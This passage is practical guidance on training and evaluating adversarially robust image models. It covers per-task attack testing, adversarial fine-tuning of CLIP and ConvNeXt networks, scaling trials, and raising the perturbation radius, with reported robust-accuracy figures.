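The test is to run a strong white-box attack on each task separately and check that accuracy on each meets a set minimum, because an average across tasks can hide failures like FARE's on aircraft.

If only a few tasks fail, the next option is adversarial fine-tuning on those tasks. With a Swin-B and one attack step, this takes about 3.3 A100-hours for a dataset the size of CIFAR-10.

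If most tasks fail, a better shared encoder makes more sense. ΔCLIP would help with cars and aircraft, but it needs roughly five times as much computation per image as FARE's ViT-L. It would not help with satellite images, which need separate training.

Fine-tuning CLIP on captioned web pictures is an alternative to full adversarial pretraining that needs less compute. With a small ViT-B/32, Xing and colleagues averaged 55.8% clean and 38.4% robust accuracy. But they trained and tested at a radius of only 1/255, so it would be wise to repeat the test at the required radius before relying on this approach.

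### The highest robust accuracy at any cost

Even with an unlimited budget, the first thing to try is the most robust public network for the dataset, or for the most similar one. The networks to try are AdvXL's released weights for ImageNet and those of Bartoldson and colleagues for CIFAR-10. On a new task, adversarially fine-tuning such a network gives a baseline that any larger project should beat.

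Small adversarial training runs can show whether the baseline is good enough. They should cover several network sizes and increasing amounts of data, with the learning rate tuned for each amount. If robust accuracy is still rising steadily and is projected to pass the baseline at a size within budget, the next step is a full-length run with as much varied data as possible. If the trend levels off below the baseline, more computation with the same recipe is unlikely to help, and improving the data or architecture should come first.

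A full adversarial training run can start from pretrained weights. Singh and colleagues adversarially trained a normally pretrained ConvNeXt-B for 250 epochs and reached 56.3% robust accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255. Nothing in the evidence suggests that starting from random weights would have given a better final result.

Raising the perturbation radius after training doesn't require a new run from scratch. A ConvNeXt-B fine-tuned from 4/255 to 8/255 for 25 epochs reached 33.2% under AutoAttack, compared with 28.7% for the best earlier network, an XCiT-L trained from scratch at 8/255 for 110 epochs. The architectures and augmentation differed, so the starting point may explain only part of the gap, but a 25-epoch trial takes little compute compared with a second full run.
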